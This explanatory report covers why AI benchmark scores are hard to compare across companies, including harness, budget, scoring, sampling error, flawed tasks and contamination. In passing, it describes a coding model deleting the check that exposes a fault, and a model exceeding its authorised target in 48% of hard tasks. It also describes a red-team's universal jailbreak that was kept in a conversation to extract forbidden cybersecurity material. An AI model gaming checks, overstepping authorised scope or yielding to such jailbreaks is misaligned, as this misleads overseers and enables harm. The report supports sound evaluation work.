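# Shared Benchmarks and Common Measures of AI Capability and Risk

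## What a shared measure of AI consists of

A common measure of artificial intelligence is a test whose tasks, conditions, scoring and reporting several companies have accepted, so that a score from one company means the same as a score from another. Other industries have long had such measures. *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) gives five-star car safety ratings and standard speed tests for computer hardware as examples. AI has many tests but few common measures. The companies that build the leading models mostly choose the tests, run them and publish the scores themselves.

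Suppose a firm wants a model to write software and is choosing between two large language models of mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both have scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a terminal. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares the published figures. OpenAI reported 82.5% for Terra and 78.9% for Opus 4.8, while Anthropic reported 82.7% for Opus 4.8 using a testing program called mini-SWE-agent. Terra is therefore either 3.6 points ahead or 0.2 points behind, and the firm cannot tell which. The figures can differ without either company having made a mistake, because the score depends on more than the model.

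### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a common academic definition, by Raji and colleagues, which adds that the dataset and metric must represent some task or ability. Anyone can inspect the tasks and the rule, but the claim about what they represent has to be argued for and may be wrong. An evaluation is any test or measurement of an AI system, including running a benchmark. Usage varies, though. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of state bodies that test AI, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself and notes that others call this a benchmark.

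A model is the trained network, in practice a very large collection of numbers, its weights. What a customer uses is a system: the model together with instructions, tools and safeguards. One model can make several systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes them for vetted users. (A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model. This one runs to more than 200 pages.)

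The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, and the rules for retrying a failed step or giving up. Some researchers call it a "scaffold". Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a system can give, for instance by rewording the instructions or choosing a harness that suits the model. The budget is the limit on the attempts, time, money or tokens the system may use on a task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

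### Six things to agree on

Companies can agree separately on the quality they want to measure, the tasks, the test conditions, the scoring, the reporting, and the threshold at which a result calls for action. Each of these leaves room for different choices. In an invented example, two companies decide to compare their coding models on 50 bugs from real programs.

The two companies first need to agree on what the 50 bugs test. One may want to know whether a model can repair a fault in code it has never seen, and the other how many hours the model would save a working programmer. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define this "measurement construct" precisely and in advance. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which summarises a review of about 110 studies, reports that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are meant to assess, so nobody can judge whether they succeed.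 Companies have yet to agree on definitions for newer quantities. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both publish data on how much AI speeds up their own work, but they have not agreed on a unit.

Suppose the two companies settle on repairing faults. Each task then consists of a faulty program, a description of the symptom, and hidden checks that pass only when the fault is gone. Someone still has to pick the 50 tasks, and if the bugs are easy, every leading model will score near 100% and the test will not separate them. Tests with the same name can also contain different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model in the same family as Terra, scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 34.4% on version 3.0 and 37.3% on version 4.0, though the model had not got worse. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 system card. OpenAI's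 *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a rival model, gives Claude scores under the official settings instead.

Suppose both companies now load the same 50 bugs. One runs its model inside its commercial coding tool, where the model can execute the program, keep notes and try again. The other uses a bare loop with little memory. This difference can greatly affect scores, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the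 output tokens.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the official harness and 99.9% in one with those features, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. In the official harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest, while in the other harness it never fell below 96.7%. In ARC Prize's view, the official harness shows how models compare through one neutral interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize has promised to publish both results with labels, which is probably the best a benchmark's owner can do.

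The test conditions also include the token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the final score was not an upper limit.

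Researchers disagree about how far such cases generalise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. For example, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness span only 4.9 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds a control that most such comparisons lack, which is to rerun the same harness with nothing changed. On its hard task set, switching to a new harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did a plain rerun. Effects beyond this rerun variation appeared only in particular pairings of model and harness. The harness's effect on rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates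 how similar the rankings of models stay when the harness changes, and gets 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, where a higher figure means closer agreement. The two companies with their 50 bugs therefore cannot assume that the harness has no effect on their results, or that it explains any gap they find. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using one harness for both models or running both models in several and reporting how much the results change.

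Even with the conditions fixed, the companies can still count successes differently. Suppose a model always repairs 30 of the 50 bugs, repairs another 10 half the time, and never repairs the last 10. With one attempt per bug, it will average 35 repairs, or 70%. If a bug counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, each of the uncertain ten has a 15 in 16 chance of being solved, so the expected total rises to 39.4, or 79%. The gap was similar on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, where OpenAI reported 88.0% for Astra in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. NAAIMES allows testers some freedom in how they prompt each model, since a prompt that suits one may handicap another, but it calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for all.

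A shared measure also includes a report of the results. On 50 tasks with one attempt at each, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so another model's 75% is very weak evidence that it is better. Careful elicitation increases the error because it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. NAAIMES advises testers to tune their prompts on one part of the tasks and, as a rule of thumb, to keep 20 to 30% aside for the final score. That would leave 10 to 15 tasks and roughly double the error. A reader needs to know the number of tasks and attempts, the standard error and how the prompts were tuned, along with the version of the tasks, the harness, the budget and any checks for cheating. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers results from 35 developers into a common format. Terminal-Bench lists the harness beside the model. Its version 3.0 list has GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex at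 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code at 33.8%, a difference of less than one of the 74 tasks.

Readers can miss a difference in test conditions even when it is disclosed. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned Astra's special harness in a footnote. Both numbers spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Sol's score came from the official harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had left this out. Astra scored 62.7% in the official harness, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol but a smaller one than the table showed.

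Last, somebody has to act on the score. A manager who lets a model's repairs go live without review if it scores above 75% will accept the four-attempt score and reject the single-attempt one. Another manager, whose bugs are in a payment system, might insist on 95%. AI companies also have to decide how to act on scores for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on their September 2026 models. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity and gave Fable's safeguards a wider margin.

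Some thresholds are descriptions of what a model could do, not numbers. Anthropic's CB-1 level for chemical and biological risk means that a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 means that it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". A rival could accept every score Anthropic reported and still place the model at CB-2.

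### Capability, behaviour and risk

The bug test measures what a system can do. How the system tends to behave and how much harm is likely once people use it each need a different measurement.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Passing a test is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one. A model that fails to repair a bug may lack the skill, or it may have been given a poor harness or too small a budget, or refused because of a safeguard.

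Behaviour, called propensity in the technical literature, is what a system tends to do when it has several options. A coding model that can fix a fault may instead delete the check that exposes it. A higher score on a propensity scale is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses risk aversion as an example: a system choosing between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 can do badly by being too reckless or too cautious. The same study found that systems of similar capability differ in their propensities, and that these differences predict how well they perform. *PropensityBench* (2025), which puts models under pressure to use harmful tools, also found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe conduct. OpenAI's figures for two of its own models show a similar pattern. Astra was the more capable attacker, succeeding on 42.4% of ExploitGym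 tasks against Sol's 30.3%. But in a separate test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend on deployment. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) lists the number of potential users, open release and integration with other systems among the early signs of risk. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but pose different risks because their safeguards and customers differ. Risk estimates can also change without a new capability score. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

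Capability results still constrain risk estimates, mostly when a model fails. A model that plainly fails a simplified version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the real one, so testers can often stop there. Testers learn much less from a pass because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it or whether its deployment would permit the harm. The US standards agency NIST still lists as an open research question how well pre-release tests predict risks and effects after release.

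### Who produces the measurements

Most of the figures that reach the public come from AI companies. Anthropic ran most of its Fable and Mythos tests in-house and took most rivals' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards. Academic groups and open communities write many of the benchmarks. Consortia such as MLCommons, a non-profit association with industry members, try to turn tests into standards. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models they did not build, with access that the developers grant.

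State institutes started late and have so far worked mainly on method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 with a draft guide, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators in July. The advice covers the choice of tasks, the conditions, the scoring and the records testers should keep, but excludes the interpretation of results.

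## Why published scores are rarely comparable

AI companies often report different benchmarks in their launch announcements. When two companies report the same benchmark, they have usually run it in different ways. Even if they had matched every setting, a gap of a few points between their scores could be due to chance.

### Few benchmarks in common

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted how often model builders choose the same tests. They picked 11 builders by their standing in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' answers, and in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven are Western (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements of 139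 models released in 2025. The announcements for 27 models mentioned none, and those for the other 112 yielded 231 benchmarks.

Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one builder's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. About 32 were used by four or more of the eleven builders. The researchers ranked the benchmarks' popularity by multiplying the number of builders using each one by the number of releases and taking the square root, so that a company with many releases would not dominate. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, ranked first, closely followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that are difficult to answer with a web search, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth-ranked benchmark in 16.0%. Rankings also differed by region. GPQA Diamond ranked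 first among Western builders and eighth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench ranked first among Chinese builders and sixth among Western ones.

Builders also disagree about what a shared benchmark measures. Only 53.7% of announcements presented LiveCodeBench as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader comparing "reasoning" scores from two announcements may therefore be comparing a programming test with a science exam.

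The study probably overstates the fragmentation in one respect. It covers models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and a builder of text models has no use for a video benchmark. It also leaves out system cards, where companies usually put their safety tests, and none of the 231 advertised benchmarks measured safety. But Baack and colleagues treated variants of a benchmark as one unless the logic of the test differed fundamentally, so two companies count as sharing a benchmark even if they ran it so differently that nobody can compare the scores.

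### One benchmark, many set-ups

SWE-bench Verified, seventh in the study's ranking, is a good example. It has 500 reported bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model receives a description and the project's code, edits the code, and passes if the edited code passes a set of tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 and later stopped using it because of flaws in the tasks. Until then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran it with the following settings. A trial is one run through the tasks, and a dash marks a setting that is unclear.

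| Release | Tasks | Tools | Reasoning | Trials averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | command line, file editor, planning tool | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 | command line, file editor | off | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | apparently the same two | apparently off | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | – | on | 25 |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | – | on, maximum effort | 5 |
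| OpenAI, from o3-mini to GPT-5 | 477 | – | varies by model | 4, where stated |
| Gemini 3 | apparently 500 | command line, file operations, submit button | – | 10 |

Anthropic changed its method in nearly every release, which makes its scores hard to compare over time. In the Opus 4.6 system card's table of SWE-bench Verified scores, only two models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, were tested with the same procedure. OpenAI was more consistent, but it gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling the model to verify its solutions thoroughly. The same prompt did not help o3, the older model OpenAI used for comparison. This is a fair way to show each model near its best, but readers cannot tell how much of GPT-5's lead came from the prompt.

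The number of trials affects a score greatly if the company picks the best result, but little if it averages them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports that Opus 4 scored 72.5% in ordinary runs and 79.4% in a "high compute" version. For the higher score, the model wrote several solutions in parallel, Anthropic discarded those that broke the tests visible to the model, and a separate scoring model chose among the rest. This isn't cheating, since the hidden tests played no part and a customer could build the same thing, but the two scores come from different systems.

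OpenAI's treatment of AIME changed similarly. It scored o1 by a majority vote among 64 answers and o3 by a vote among 8. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the voting and allowed tools, and it warned readers in a footnote not to compare scores with tools directly to scores without them.

Companies still mix testing methods within a single table of scores. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, explains that most rival models' scores come from their developers' own reports. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, Google ran its own model five times in an internal version of its coding product, Antigravity. For MMMU-Pro, a test with images, it ran Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 itself, but not GPT-5.5. Google deserves credit for publishing these details, having said much less about Gemini 2.5, but they mainly show that the scores in different columns were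 not measured the same way.

### What the missing tasks are worth

The difference between 477 and 500 tasks seems to be the most obvious flaw in these comparisons, and its effect is easy to bound. Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 80.1%. Its score on the full set would be between 76.4% (382 of 500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 81.0% (405 of 500), if it solved them all. A rival that scores 79% on the full set could therefore be anywhere from 2.6 points ahead to 2.0 points behind.

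The range is uneven because the model solves most tasks. Leaving tasks out can raise its score by up to 3.7 points but lower it by only 0.9. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT‑4.1's score of 54.6% on 477 tasks falls to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures. OpenAI left them out because their solutions would not run on its infrastructure, which has no obvious connection with how hard they are for a model. If a model would solve the missing tasks at its usual rate, leaving them out does not change its score.

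The evidence suggests that OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks has little effect on scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research organisation's own runs of the benchmark, describes a similar omission of 16 tasks, which could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's published result without those tasks, it went from 59.9% to 59.8%, and models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI omitted a different set of tasks. Still, omitted tasks are probably among the least important mismatches between published scores, although they are the easiest to see.

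### The scoring program

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard that included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper, although the questions were identical. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the program that ran the exam.

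Three such programs were in use. The benchmark's original program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer. A model could therefore earn the point even if it gave some other word a higher probability. Stanford University's program, HELM, had the model write its answer and gave credit only for the right letter. The third, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether the word "Question" came first.

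LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's program. The ranking of the models also changed. Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA-65B by 7.8 points with the original program but led it by 3.9 with EleutherAI's. GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to random guessing with the other two programs, scored about seven points higher with EleutherAI's. Because the differences varied by model, adding a constant to every score could not have corrected the leaderboard.

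EleutherAI's volunteers rewrote their code to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that gave every model the same simple prompts and published all the raw prompts and answers. An outsider can use these to find such a discrepancy in an afternoon.

Newer tests have the same weakness. OpenAI found that GPT-4o scored about 46% on GPQA when a fixed text pattern extracted its final answers and about 54% when another model extracted them. The extraction method changed GPT-4.1's score by less than a point. The launch table listed GPT-4o at 46.0% and GPT-4.1 at 66.3%, a gap of 20 points that would have been about 12 if a model had extracted the answers.

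Many benchmarks also use a model to grade free-form answers, and the choice of grader can change both scores and rankings. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini by 43.8% to 39.9% under the default grader. When o3-mini did the grading, it beat GPT-4.5 by 50.2% to 50.1%. GPT-4o gained even more from the change than o3-mini did, which suggests that o3-mini was not simply favouring its own answers.

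IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports gaps of up to 20 points between scores on nominally identical tests. Readers can seldom find the cause because developers rarely publish the settings they used. In the results that IBM and its partners collected, providers disclosed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, less than a quarter of the time. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), the paper on that collection, points out that even the main testing programs save their results in incompatible formats.

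### Sampling error

Suppose two companies do agree on every setting. Their benchmark is still only a sample of the tasks its authors might have chosen, and with 500 other faults from similar projects the same model would get a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, attempting each once, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

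For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.16 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The score would fall within two standard errors of the model's long-run average about 95% of the time, so a score of 80% suggests a long-run average of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

Each score in a comparison has its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Two scores near 80% must differ by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Many of the leads companies advertise are smaller than that. The problem is worst on short tests. AIME 2025, the most widely shared benchmark of its year, has 30 problems, so at 80% the standard error of each score is 7.3 points, and two scores must differ by about 20 points.

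Running more trials per task reduces a score's standard error only modestly. Suppose a model always solves 350 of 500 tasks, never solves another 50, and solves the remaining 100 half the time, for an average score of 80%. The standard error is 1.79 points with one trial, 1.55 with five, and 1.50 with 25. More trials reduce the error from chance on the 100 uncertain tasks, but not the error from the choice of 500 tasks. They help much more if only these 500 tasks matter, since the standard error then falls from 1.0 point with one trial to 0.2 with 25, but few buyers plan to use a model on those exact tasks.

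Comparing the models task by task is an easier way to gain precision. Both models are usually tested on the same tasks, whereas the 5-point rule assumes that each company drew its own sample. A task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so if the sample happens to be easy, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes.

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a lead of 3 percentage points. Both solve the same 370 tasks, A alone solves 30, B alone solves 15, and neither solves the other 85. Only the 45 tasks that exactly one model solves help determine which is better. The standard error of the difference is about √45 / 500, or 1.3 points, so the lead is more than twice its standard error and is probably real. A reader with only the two totals would have to use the formula for independent samples, which gives a standard error of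 2.6 points, and could not tell whether the lead was real.

The gain depends on how much the models overlap in the tasks they solve. If A alone had solved 60 tasks and B alone 45, the totals would still be 400 and 385, but the error would be 2.0 points and A's lead could easily be luck. A reader needs the result for each task to tell the two cases apart, but launch announcements give only totals. Models tested on different task sets can still be compared on the tasks they share. OpenAI published the names of its 23 missing tasks, so a rival with results for all 500 could use the other 477.

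This arithmetic doesn't account for differences in how companies ran the test. An 8-point gap is far outside sampling error on 500 tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro differs by more than 8 points between two harnesses.

### Harness and budget

Epoch AI's own scores have changed for this reason. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, computing environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, then re-ran the most important models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI now excludes all results from before the upgrade from its main chart.

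Epoch AI concludes that the harness affects scores on this benchmark as much as the model's raw ability does. That is too strong as a general rule, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that switching harnesses often changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same one. Both findings can be true if most reasonable harnesses are about equally good but a few features make a very large difference for particular models.

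Coding scores can depend on how the model is asked to edit files. Aider's polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises, comes in two formats. The model either rewrites the whole file or lists only the passages to replace, which is faster and cheaper. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI trained specifically for the second format, scored 51.6% in the first and 52.9% in the second. GPT-4o scored 30.7% and 18.2%. GPT-4.1's lead is therefore about 21 points in the first format and 35 in the second, although the choice of format has little to do with understanding programs.

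The token budget matters most on long tasks. After each step, the harness typically sends the model the task's whole history again, so a task with twice as many steps uses about four times as many tokens. A cap on tokens therefore effectively limits how long a task the model can finish. Epoch AI allows two million new tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, plus 20 million that the model re-reads from storage, and finds that models almost never reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

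The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. Raising the budget tenfold from 10 million tokens improved performance there by up to 59%, and performance had still not levelled off. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have published a score that was accurate for that budget but underestimated what a patient attacker could do. In a separate study by the institute, more computing time raised agents' success rates by up to 25%, with particularly large gains in cybersecurity and software development. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* adds that the tokens a model needs increase with the time a human expert would take over the same task. A budget that was once generous will therefore limit scores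 as models take on longer tasks.

Equal budgets are also hard to define. Two models with the same token limit may differ tenfold in price, and a cheap model can make many attempts for the cost of one by an expensive model. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure success over repeated attempts. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts at $5 each costs $25 per success on average, while one that succeeds on 60% at $30 each costs $50. The second model scores higher, but the first is better value for anyone who can recognise a correct result and discard the failures. The same calculation applies to attackers, for whom a 2% success rate may be enough.

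### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

No single harness or budget is correct, because testers want to know different things. In May 2026 OpenAI proposed that evaluators start from the claim they want to support and choose the set-up to fit it. OpenAI distinguished claims about how well a system can perform at its best, which of several systems is better, and whether a system's safeguards hold.

To show what a system can do at its strongest, evaluators should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. They should publish these and their reasons for thinking them realistic. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report it as a lower bound. OpenAI regards a weak harness in this kind of test as a measurement error, because if a model could have done the task with better memory, the test did not measure what it was meant to measure.

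To show that one system beats another, evaluators should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use one harness for all the systems, or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR as an example, which runs every model in a batch through the same tasks with a few reusable harnesses. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models. Evaluators may still compare systems that each use their own best harness, but they should label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

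Evaluators who want to show that safeguards hold should mount the strongest attack a realistic opponent could, within a stated budget. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. The jailbreak drew out forbidden material across the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed in the same requests could have truthfully reported that the model resists simple prompting, and a careless reader might have concluded that it also resists experts. Conversely, an attack with an unrealistically large budget makes safeguards look weaker than they are in practice.

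The scheme is useful because it explains how a company can report 90% in its own harness and an outsider 70% in a plain one, yet both may be right because they are making different claims. The scheme does not cover a model's behavioural tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users. OpenAI leaves that open because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that occur.

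OpenAI also has a stake in how the comparison is set up. It offers the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding systems from different companies. Using Codex would keep the conditions identical, but OpenAI built it and uses it with its own models, so a rival could reasonably ask for a harness that neither company designed.

### A standard harness or each model's best

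Several independent testers run every model in the same simple harness. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, uses one set-up for all models to keep the comparison fair, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives each model a single tool, the command line, so that the result depends on the model and not on the engineering around it. This approach is cheap and easy to repeat, and no company can raise its score by having engineers improve its own harness.

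But identical conditions can still favor some models. If Aider's benchmark had used only the format that lists replacements, every model would have faced the same rules, but GPT-4o would have looked much worse than it was. Developers train their models with certain tools in mind, and a harness without those tools handicaps some models more than others. A plain harness also differs from what most customers use. Someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code wants to know how well each product works, but a test in a plain harness compares only their underlying models.

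Letting each company use its best harness solves that problem, but the scores then reflect effort as well as ability, and outsiders cannot measure the effort. A company that tests a rival's model has a strong incentive to tune the harness for its own model more carefully, and may do so without noticing. OpenAI concedes that the ideal, a harness tailored to every combination of task and system, is currently impractical.

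The best-harness score is probably more useful to a customer deciding what to buy, provided that they can buy the same harness. It is probably also more useful for estimating danger, because a low score from a clumsy set-up can make a model seem safer than it is. The standard harness is better for tracking progress or judging whether one laboratory has trained a better model than another.

Since the same test results serve all these readers, one proposal is to publish both scores. An outside evaluator would run each model in a standard set-up and again with the company's own tools. ARC Prize has already promised this for its puzzle games, and Epoch AI supplements its plain harness with runs in Claude Code and Codex. The gap between the two scores would also be informative. If a model gains 20 points in its maker's harness, a customer who plans to build a different one should not expect the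 higher score. Reporting both scores doubles the cost, though, and it works only if people compare scores from the same kind of set-up, since a company can still put its own best score beside a rival's standard one.

Until outsiders run the tests, the companies could agree on a method for each public benchmark and publish a joint report with results for current and retired models. Including retired models matters because any standard harness will need updating, as Epoch AI's did. After each update, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless somebody retests the older models, which is possible only while their makers keep them available.

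## What makes a score misleading

If every company ran the same tasks in the same harness, with the same budget and scoring program, readers could compare the scores, but all of them might still be too high or too low as measures of what the models can do. The error can also differ between models, so a faulty test may rank them wrongly even under identical conditions.

### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to write fair tasks. The tests used to grade a model's bug fix came with the fix that a human programmer had written for the same bug. OpenAI had three engineers independently check each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

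OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a solution that works but uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one of them.

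Flaws like these make scores too low. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that correctly did everything the descriptions requested, but never guessed an unstated requirement, might score no more than about 84%. The audit provides little information about the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which would make scores too high.

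OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

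Models can still pass broken tasks. The highest-scoring model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain up to about 69 of those passes, since the engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. The model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the answers in training.

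The remedy is to audit the tasks before companies adopt them, and again when models seem to have stopped improving. Audits are getting cheaper because AI agents can now run the tests and inspect failed attempts. If companies have published the result for each task, they can drop a broken task and recalculate every model's score. They should decide which tasks to drop without looking at who would benefit.

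### Contamination

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data or somewhere the model can look them up. It raises scores by different amounts for different models. SWE-bench Verified was easily contaminated because its bugs and their fixes come from public code that many companies train on.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1.

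OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to vary its questions, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced fixes or exact details of descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one task's description and the complete fix when given only the task's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result.

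Contamination is especially misleading when the tests are too strict. A correct fix will fail if it doesn't use the function name the tests require, but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply that name. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill. OpenAI gave this as its reason for dropping the benchmark.

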